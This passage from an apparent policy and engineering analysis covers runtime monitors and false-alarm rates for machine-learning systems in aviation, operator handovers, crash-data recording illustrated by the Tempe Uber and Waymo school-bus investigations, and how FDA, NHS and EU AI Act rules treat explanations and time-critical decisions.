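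On an artificial data set, the monitor reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96, which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one usable and one unusable image 96% of the time.

That is a good result, but it is less impressive when unusable images are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 approaches occur in conditions the network cannot handle, and that the monitor gives each approach one score. The table shows how a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 would perform at three thresholds if the scores in both groups of approaches followed bell curves of equal width.

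| False-alarm rate | Unusual approaches caught | Unusual approaches missed | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 56 | 44 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 73 | 100 | 21% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If p is the share of unusual approaches, d the share of them that the monitor catches and a the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

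Because only one approach in 1,000 is dangerous here, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones. At the middle setting, a pilot who makes 400 approaches a year would see about four alerts a year, but a correct one only every four or five years. The monitor would still miss nearly half of the dangerous approaches.

An engineer can try to avoid this trade-off by having the system issue an alert only after several images in a row trigger it. That removes brief, random alerts, but it takes seconds, and a mistaken score is likely to persist because consecutive images are nearly identical. A cross-check against a radio landing aid should help more because the aid tends to fail for different reasons.

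### Where monitors fail

Some failures are unrelated to the threshold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three conditions that people often treat as one. An image can be outside the operational design domain, for example if it shows a runway in snow and the approval excludes snow. It can be inside the domain but unlike the training data. It can also be outside the model's scope, which means that this particular model will get it wrong, even if the image resembles the training data.

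Many monitors measure the second condition, but the crew cares about the last. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work finding that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error, since models handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones. They also note that most novelty detectors are designed for classifying whole images, and few for finding an object within an image, as the runway detector does.

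The monitor built by Valentin and colleagues directly addresses the model's scope. They argue that an image may meet every condition of the design domain, and several networks may agree on it, even though the network has not found the features it needs. This is a practical worry because the runway may be less than ten pixels wide in an image taken several kilometres away, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. A check for implausible output could easily miss such an error.

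The paper's monitor has not yet been shown to work outside the laboratory. The images came from two simulators and two satellite sources, so the AUROC of 0.96 does not show how the monitor would respond to a wet lens on a real aircraft. About a fifth of the patterns it relies on are style rather than content, so it might partly be reacting to how the image looks.

Novelty scores can also rate unfamiliar inputs as familiar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, as more probable than the animal and vehicle photographs. Delseny and colleagues cite this result as a warning about one of the more promising approaches.

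Confidence values have a similar weakness. They are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the outputs labelled "90%" are correct. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that good calibration on familiar data did not carry over to shifted data. An applicant's system could therefore satisfy EXP-04 in the tests and still show the crew an inflated confidence value in fog, when they most need an accurate one. This is a reason to pair the confidence value with the design-domain alert on the display, and to hide the value when the alert is on.

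### How much the operator needs at each degree of autonomy

An alert starts a response, and the person who receives it may need more information. Delseny and colleagues consider full autonomy, handover and supervision, and conclude that how much more the person needs depends on how far the system works alone.

When a system is fully autonomous, explanations serve the engineers who analyse its failures. They look for the root cause of a failure and for other situations in which the model would fail in the same way. Those situations are hard to identify because they depend on what the model learned in training, which nobody wrote down.

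In a handover, a system that has been working alone meets a situation it cannot manage and passes control to a person. That person must very quickly understand the situation, why they have to take over, what problem the system could not solve and which actions are available. Delseny and colleagues argue that this requires understanding the system's function and limits, but not the model's internal logic, and that explaining that logic may even be counterproductive when the person has to react fast. In their view, it is more useful for the person to understand the fail-safe strategy, which is the plan by which the system and the person keep things safe after the handover.

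Training can provide most of the explanation in advance. A crew that knows the detector needs clear runway markings and has practised the go-around will immediately understand the warning "Markings not visible: go around".

An operator supervising a system watches it throughout and overrides it when they disagree. For vehicles, Delseny and colleagues want the operator to see instantly what the system has decided and what in the surroundings led to the decision. They suggest using augmented reality to mark the threats and the planned path on the driver's view. A doctor reviewing a model's diagnosis has more time and needs a fuller explanation, because they must understand why the model chose this diagnosis over the others.

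The argument about handovers is convincing, but explanations for supervision are technically harder to produce than they seem. To mark the object that caused a decision, the system has to compute a local explanation in a fraction of a second, and such explanations may not be faithful to how the system made the decision. It is much easier to mark whatever the system has detected. But if a car brakes because of a shadow on the road and the display puts a box around the lorry ahead, it gives the driver a plausible but false explanation.

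### What experiments with drivers found

In a driving-simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control of a car on a motorway when it was not urgent. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. But individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, so a system that allowed only enough time for the typical driver would not give the slowest drivers enough.

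In *Take Over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With the shorter warning, drivers decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Even if an explanation slows drivers down slightly, their response could therefore be better if they use the time to look around. Studies of handover messages should measure what people did as well as how fast they did it.

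*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies, gives some support to the case for training. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover tended to respond faster, and drivers holding a device responded more slowly. Practising a procedure, as EXP-18 envisages, may therefore save a crew more time than a better-worded message.

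*Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) is the closest test of the argument about supervision. Drivers used a simulated car that could brake by itself, and heard a message just before it did. Hearing only the action ("The car is braking") led to poor driving. Hearing only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") led to better driving, and drivers preferred it. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. So naming the triggering object in a couple of words does seem useful, and announcing only the action may be a poor way to keep a warning short.

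None of these experiments gave drivers an explanation of a model's inner logic. The claim that one would slow them is inferred from how little time they have to read it. Pilots also differ from drivers because they train for specific failures and usually share the work with a colleague, but a pilot who takes over has more to work out than whether to brake or steer.

### Alarms without a reason

One objection to very short messages is that people who do not know the reason for an alarm will either ignore it or obey it blindly. There is good evidence that people ignore unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. If pilots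 did the same at the middle setting in the table above, they would respond to about one alert in twenty. Of the 100 dangerous approaches, the monitor would catch 56, and the crews would act on about three of those.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 conflict alerts from American control centres, 45% of which were false. Experienced controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored genuine conflicts or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often started to solve the conflict before the alert appeared.

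As with explanations, the difference is probably whether people can check the alert. The controllers could look at the two aircraft it named, while the students had nothing to compare it with. If a novelty monitor displayed only "Unfamiliar input", a controller would be in much the same position as the students, but "Unusually slow for this altitude" would give the controller something to check. False alerts were also far less common in the control centres than the 95% in the table, so even controllers might lose patience with a novelty monitor.

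Designers sometimes want crews to obey a warning without question. When two airliners are about to collide, their collision-avoidance systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend, without giving a reason. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although their system was directing them to climb. They collided with a cargo jet that was descending as its own system directed, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. A longer message would have done little to help that crew, who had conflicting instructions and needed a firm rule about which to follow.

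Requiring the crew to obey a warning without question makes sense when the system is more reliable than anything they could work out in the time left. It doesn't make sense for a learned model whose monitor is wrong 19 times out of 20, unless obeying a false warning does little harm. A go-around at 500 feet uses some fuel and a few minutes, so the rule might be justified for "Go around" even with a poor monitor, but not for "Turn left immediately" in busy airspace.

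### When no operator is present

In Proposed Issue 03, EASA considers operations in which the human is present only remotely, or not at all. With remote oversight, nobody is watching between alerts, so nobody will notice a danger that the monitor misses. This is a reason to set the alert threshold lower than in a cockpit, but one person may be responsible for many aircraft and would then receive the false alarms from all of them. The person who responds to an alert also starts with no knowledge of the situation, so the alert has to describe it.

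Suppose that someone oversees 20 drones, each of which raises an alert once in ten hours, and that every alert takes six minutes to resolve. Two alerts an hour sounds comfortable. But if they arrive independently, the chance that another one comes in during those six minutes is

1 − e^(−2 × 0.1) ≈ 18%

In practice they will not always be independent. A bank of fog could push all 20 drones out of their design domain within minutes, and the person would most need to know which one to deal with first. EASA warned Asia-Pacific authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough alone. It suggested they ask applicants how the design handles alerts and overrides, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

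With delegated oversight, an independent system replaces the person. It needs scores and thresholds like those above and an action it can trigger by itself, such as hovering or landing at the nearest safe site. It could respond in milliseconds, and repeated false alarms would not make it less likely to respond, although each one would still interrupt a flight.

How much the overseer helps depends on how independent it is of the model. If the model makes a dangerous error on one flight in 1,000 and the overseer misses one in 100 of those errors, an error goes uncaught on one flight in 100,000. If both learned from the same images and therefore fail in the same conditions, the overseer might miss half of the errors, and one would go uncaught on every 2,000th flight. An applicant would have to measure the overseer on the cases the model gets wrong, which are rare because the model is designed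 to avoid them.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA designed both remote oversight and oversight by a machine standing in for the human to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. Remote oversight plausibly does, but it is harder to see how oversight by a machine could, unless a person can still reach the system and stop it.

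## Explaining an accident or incident afterwards

If a runway detector misplaces the runway and the aircraft lands on the grass, investigators can spend months finding out why. They can use explanation methods that are far too slow for a crew to use in flight, and repeat the calculation as often as they like. But they depend on the data that the system was set up to record. They can tell little about a learned model's behaviour from its code, so they need at least the image that the detector received.

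### What EASA wants recorded

Two objectives in Issue 02 deal with recording. Under EXP-08, the recorded data must include the outputs of the monitors that check the design domain, the model's performance and its confidence. Under EXP-09, the applicant provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with the operator. EASA intends these recordings for three uses.

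| Use | Who does it | What the data must show | Crash-protected recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring | The organisation that uses the system, such as an airline | Deviations from expected behaviour, and whether measures against them work | Not required |
| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant | Deviations, problems between the system and its users, and inputs that drift away from the design domain | Not required |
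| Official accident investigation | The safety investigators | The exact sequence of events before the accident | Required if the system is airborne |

EASA has the same technical expectations for both kinds of routine monitoring. The data should show what each deviation was, when it happened, how severe it was, and the order of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, if possible, before it. The data should also cover a long enough period to show trends. An airline could collect them through flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flights.

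Accident investigators need more, because they also have to identify when cooperation between the system and the operator broke down. EASA accepts that this may require recording voices, or images of the operator's workstation. An airborne system needs crashworthy memory that keeps its data for long periods without power, and investigators need a way to find it in the wreckage. The conflict assistant runs in a building, so its recordings need no such protection.

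The recorder should start no later than the system and run for as long as the system operates. If it started only when an alert sounded, it would miss failures that triggered no alert.

EXP-08 may have a gap because it lists monitor outputs among the data for routine monitoring but not among the data for accident investigation. EASA allows one recorder to serve both purposes, but an applicant with two could store the monitor outputs only on the one for routine monitoring. If that recorder were destroyed in an accident, investigators would struggle to tell whether the crew ignored a low-confidence alert or never received one.

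### What it takes to rerun a decision

A system's output at time t can be written as

yₜ = f(p(rₜ), sₜ; θ)

Here r is the raw data from the sensors and p is the preprocessing, which might crop an image or fill in a missing value. The state s is what the system remembers from earlier moments, such as the past positions of an aircraft, and θ is the model's parameters. To rerun the decision and understand its effect, investigators need:

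- the raw inputs and their times
- the preprocessing settings, and any values that the system filled in
- the exact version of the model and its thresholds
- the state carried over from earlier inputs
- the state of the software and hardware
- the original outputs, to compare with the rerun
- the monitor outputs
- what the operator saw, heard and did

The hardware matters because computers can round numbers differently. Delseny and colleagues list rounding and variable response times among their concerns about implementing a model. Suppose an alert appears when confidence falls below 0.9. A value of 0.9001 in flight might become 0.8999 in a laboratory rerun, which would then show an alert that the crew never got.

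One missing item can make the reconstruction impossible. Suppose an aircraft is climbing through 30,000 feet and in three minutes will come within five nautical miles of another cruising at 34,000 feet. If it climbs at 1,800 feet a minute, it will be 1,400 feet above the other aircraft by then, but at 1,500 feet a minute it will be only 500 feet above, which is a conflict. The conflict assistant gives no warning, and the two aircraft come too close.

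The log contains every input except the aircraft's weight. Investigators take the weight from the airline's documents and rerun the model, which now predicts 1,500 feet a minute and warns of the conflict. So the assistant must have used a different weight on the day. The airline may have sent the wrong weight, or no weight may have arrived and the preprocessing filled in a typical one. Correcting the airline's data would fix only the first of these faults.

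EASA's guidance on EXP-09 mentions inputs, outputs and interactions with the operator, but not the model version or the preprocessing. Maintenance records should show which software an aircraft carried, though they are harder to rely on if the model changes often.

Recording everything can also be impractical. A camera that takes ten two-megapixel colour images a second produces about 216 gigabytes an hour without compression. If designers compress only the recording, investigators will not have the exact images that the network received. Designers could instead compress each image before it reaches the network and record that version, but the network might then be less accurate.

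A successful rerun reproduces the output but does not explain it. To find a cause, investigators have to change one thing and run the model again, as when they entered the correct weight and the warning appeared. Explanation methods can suggest what to change. Establishing how many other situations share the fault is a separate task that requires rerunning the model on many recorded flights, because the accident recording is only one case. By the formula used earlier for test images, 3,000 independent encounters without the failure would put its rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

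### The death in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had unusually good records for its investigation of a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to test automated driving hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators the trip data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data, which they used to build a timeline.

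| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately moving along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
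| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The system predicted where an object would go from its class and its earlier positions, but discarded the earlier positions whenever the class changed. With positions x₁ and x₂ at times t₁ and t₂, it could have calculated her speed across the road:

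v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it had only one position for her, so it could not calculate her speed. It treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car, although it tracked her for more than four seconds.

Uber had also designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second, in case the danger was a false alarm, without alerting the operator when the delay began. The car covered about 60 feet in that time. The system would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the impact speed.

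The records of the operator were just as important. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed system information. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact.

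### What the logs left open

Investigators could use the logs to explain convincingly why the car did not brake, largely because engineers had written the decisive rules themselves. Investigators could compare the rule about discarding earlier positions with the timeline and see its effect. If a neural network had predicted her path directly, the log would have shown the same wrong predictions, but investigators would have had no written rule to compare with them.

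NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists each label the system gave the pedestrian, but not what in the laser data made it switch from one to another. The report says the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, which helps to explain why the system never labelled her a pedestrian, but not why it classified her as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. A communication delay also left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

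Investigators could check the car's speed and movement against Volvo's own recording modules. They could not check the classifications this way, because Volvo's collision-avoidance system was switched off during the test and recorded nothing. The video also needed correcting, because it made the road look much darker than it was. When police repeated the approach at night, with an officer and a bicycle in the woman's place, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

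Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that this version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked in time. This is good evidence that the new software would have prevented the crash, but it does not isolate the cause, because Uber had changed several things at once. A better test of the cause would have been to run the original software with only the earlier positions restored.

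That would still not have shown how common the fault was. Uber's other Volvos ran the same software, the test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met jaywalkers. The company's recordings therefore probably contained other people whom the software kept reclassifying but who crossed safely. Before anyone died, engineers could have searched the recordings for objects that changed class several times while moving steadily sideways. They had little reason to look, because the test car had struck something in only two of 37 earlier crashes and incidents.

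### Newer investigations

A newer case shows why the record must cover the actions of people who are not in the vehicle. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a driverless Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Without the question and the answer, the log would show a car that stopped correctly and then drove on for no apparent reason. The report does not describe what the assistant could see. That information would help to show whether the picture was poor or the assistant was careless.

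The case also shows that the extent of a fault is hard to establish. Waymo finished updating its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses. A year later, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The query is not a finding, and Waymo says that it has had no citations since March. But a software fix would not necessarily prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer.

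Other investigators have had much less data. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford cars in 2024. In one, a dataset on the driving mode and driver alerts ended five and a half minutes before the crash. In the other, investigators had one forward-camera image per second, and the car, moving at 72 miles an hour, travelled about 106 feet between images. The NTSB concluded that without federal recording requirements, critical information about such crashes remains inconsistent and inaccessible.

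In April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to record at least whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received, and any system faults. These records would help establish whether the driver or the system was in control. They would not be enough to rerun a decision, because the minimum list includes neither the sensor data nor the software version.

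Basic data on the driver's actions can change the apparent explanation of a crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver whose car hit a house in Texas, killing a woman inside, had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Without the pedal data, investigators might have blamed the software.

### Whether recording can replace live explanation

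Good enough recordings may seem to make explanations to the operator during use unnecessary. Investigators can calculate explanations exactly, test them and discard the false ones, without distracting anyone from an emergency. One investigation can also improve a whole fleet. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Similarly, a hospital that traces a wrong diagnosis to a new type of scanner can protect later patients.

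A recording cannot help the pilot or clinician during the event, and it is useful only if someone has a reason to examine it. A doctor who accepts a plausible but wrong diagnosis from a system may never report an incident. If the system had shown that the diagnosis was based mainly on a mark at the edge of the scan, the doctor might have noticed the error and reported it. Recorders should also store any explanation exactly as the operator saw it, because explanation methods that use random sampling may produce a different one later.

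The Tempe crash is weak evidence that live explanations are needed, however. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator was looking down and needed an early warning. In Volvo's simulations, the car's standard collision-warning system, which was off during the test, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. In that time, an explanation of why the classifier switched between "vehicle" and "bicycle" would only have delayed braking.

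## Timing rules in medicine and European law

Under EASA's guidance, developers need not provide a live explanation when time is short, because EASA sees no benefit in one. American rules on medical software also treat urgent decisions as a special case, but they regulate software that might otherwise be exempt, because the clinician has no time to check its advice.

### The American test for clinical software

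The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, takes some software for health professionals out of the definition of a device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
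3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software that meets all four criteria can go on sale without FDA review. The explanation is therefore part of what makes approval unnecessary, whereas in aviation an explanation for the operator is in addition to the certifier's approval.

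FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the statutory criteria. The guidance itself is only a recommendation. Under Criterion 4, according to Innolitics' transcript of the reissued text, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the purpose, the inputs, a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and the results of clinical studies. A clinician can read most of this long before treating a patient. The output itself should add information that matters for the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

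The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which it expects to worsen when people must act urgently. In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure slightly increased reliance on AI estimates, which gives this expectation some support.

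Until this year, FDA addressed urgency under Criterion 3. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency moved it to Criterion 4 without changing its overall approach. The National Law Review noticed that the 6 January text still contained a leftover reference under Criterion 3, and the 29 January correction seems to have fixed this. Criterion 4 is the more logical place because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, but nobody has time to check it.

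### A sepsis alarm and a list of cancer drugs

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. One of FDA's examples is software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alert a professional. FDA classes this software as a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports a time-critical decision, so a better explanation would not help the developer avoid review.

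Another example is software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer, using outcomes reported in clinical studies. This software is not a device. The oncologist can see which studies most closely match the patient, read the full reports and look up the warnings for each drug. The decision is not urgent, and FDA expects the oncologist to have the time and training to assess the studies.

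FDA also describes several pairs of programs that differ mainly in urgency. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against the programs on the left, even though each gives only one recommendation or estimate.

| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
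| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

As Covington points out, FDA has not defined "time-critical". Some of the agency's other examples are also hard to reconcile. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt. But software that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital care is a device, partly because FDA considers that decision time-critical.

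Non-urgent use does not by itself exempt software from being classed as a device. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. FDA still classes it as a device because the developer hasn't adequately disclosed the inputs, described the training and validation data in enough detail, or told the clinician which variables most influenced the recommendation. Identifying those variables is a local explanation, so an exempt model apparently needs to come with one.

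The guidance does not require evidence that the explanation accurately describes the model. Under the guidance, developers may need usability tests, but those can only show that clinicians understand the explanation. A developer could give a clear, plausible but false account of a model, conclude that the software is exempt, and sell it without a certifier examining the account. This is a serious weakness because the test for exemption relies on the clinician to catch mistakes.

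The two regimes also give developers opposite incentives. An applicant to EASA may gain by calling a situation time-critical, while a developer under FDA's rules has a reason to understate the urgency, because urgent software needs more regulatory work. FDA's rule seems safer, since operators least able to check the advice get software that someone else has reviewed. But FDA's guidance does not say what a regulated sepsis alarm should explain to the nurse.

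### Whether time to review is enough

Criterion 4 rests on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for advice will not rely mainly on the advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues came close to testing this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). In an online survey, 457 American clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each case included a chest X-ray. About half the clinicians saw an AI model's predictions alone, and the others also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model.

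The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. In principle, a heat map that highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray could reveal such a bias.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The heat maps therefore gave little protection against the biased model, although the clinicians had no patients waiting for an answer.

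A smaller experiment found little benefit from explanations even without deliberate bias. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second gain was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the readings with AI came later. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

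These experiments suggest that FDA should not assume that clinicians who have an explanation and enough time will detect a bad recommendation. They do not refute FDA's approach, however. Software that analyses X-rays or brain scans fails Criterion 1, so FDA regulates it regardless of what it explains. A heat map also gives a clinician much less to check than a list of studies with the number of patients in each.

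### Five checkpoints for the NHS

In Britain, two National Health Service (NHS) standards govern the safety of health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, argues in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that the standards assume software has predictable logic and do not define what evidence of a model's reasoning the safety file should contain. The NHS has not adopted the paper's proposal.

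It adds explanations to existing safety documents at five checkpoints, and partly illustrates this with a simulated system that predicts sepsis. The first checkpoint is hazard identification, where engineers use global explanations to look for bias. In the simulation, SHAP values from many patients showed that the model relied too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The model might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, and this risk went into the hazard log.

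The second checkpoint is validation, where local explanations show whether individual predictions fit medical knowledge. After retraining, the simulated model's inputs influenced its predictions more evenly, and LIME explanations matched what doctors would expect. The third is clinical evaluation, where clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations. The fourth comes at release, when the developer summarises the findings in the safety case, the document used to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable. The fifth is surveillance after release, to see whether the explanations drift over time.

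The proposal handles documentation sensibly, and Gigiu treats explanations as supporting evidence alongside performance tests. But the example includes a more balanced SHAP plot and no detection rates, so it does not show that the model misses fewer patients. The second checkpoint could also penalise a model for a correct prediction that surprises doctors. None of the five checkpoints specifies what a nurse should see when the alarm sounds, or how quickly. Clinical evaluation comes closest, and a hospital could use it to measure how long nurses need to read an explanation.

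### The AI Act, from documentation to decision

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties that apply before use, during use and after a decision. For example, a program that ranks emergency patients by how soon a doctor should see them is high-risk under the Act because Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, includes emergency patient triage.

Article 11 requires the program's provider, usually its developer, to prepare technical documentation before the program goes on sale, so that authorities can assess whether it complies. The documentation covers the program's general logic and main design choices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and lets smaller companies use a simplified form.

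Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under their authority, which here means the hospital rather than the nurse. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so the article leaves room for a system with no such ability.

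Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the program during use be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. If a nurse cannot interpret a ranking without knowing the reason for it, Article 14 seems to require an explanation while the nurse is deciding. But a provider could argue that good training and a clear display are enough. The article sets no deadline for an explanation and makes no exception for emergencies, though its requirements apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

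Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, and the hospital must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The logs should help identify risks and monitor the system. But for most systems the article doesn't list the data to record, so a log could comply and still lack the inputs or model version that investigators need to rerun a decision.

Article 86 gives a right to the person affected, such as a patient who waited four hours because the program ranked them as low priority. The full text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, contains these conditions:

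- The deployer took a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The hospital might answer that the program suggested low priority because temperature and pulse were normal, and that a nurse reviewed and accepted the suggestion. Article 86 does not require the hospital to explain the model's internal workings, but the hospital may be unable to name the main elements unless the provider built in a way to find them. The article sets no time limit for the answer.

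The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act has an exception for critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act?* lists the exempt systems as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include air traffic. If an exempt system cuts off a household's electricity to protect the grid, the household has no right to an explanation under that article.

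The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc points to the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people information about certain automated decisions. Those rules mainly cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so Article 86 should matter most when a person, such as the triage nurse, makes the final decision.

Many patients fall outside Article 86. A model that finds tumours in scans is typically high-risk because it is a medical device under the product laws listed in Annex I, not because of anything in Annex III. Its provider must satisfy Articles 11 to 14, but a misdiagnosed patient can't use Article 86 to ask the hospital why. By contrast, an airline that rejects a pilot's job application on the basis of an AI system's output would owe the pilot an explanation, because Annex III includes recruitment.

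### When the European duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties, including those in Articles 11 to 14, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

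The European Commission may reduce the Act's duties for medical devices before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because product-specific law already gives equal or better protection.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the rules it delayed, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A patient who asks for an explanation before then may be told that no system is legally high-risk yet, and a court might have to decide whether that justifies a refusal.

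### Why aviation comes in through Article 108

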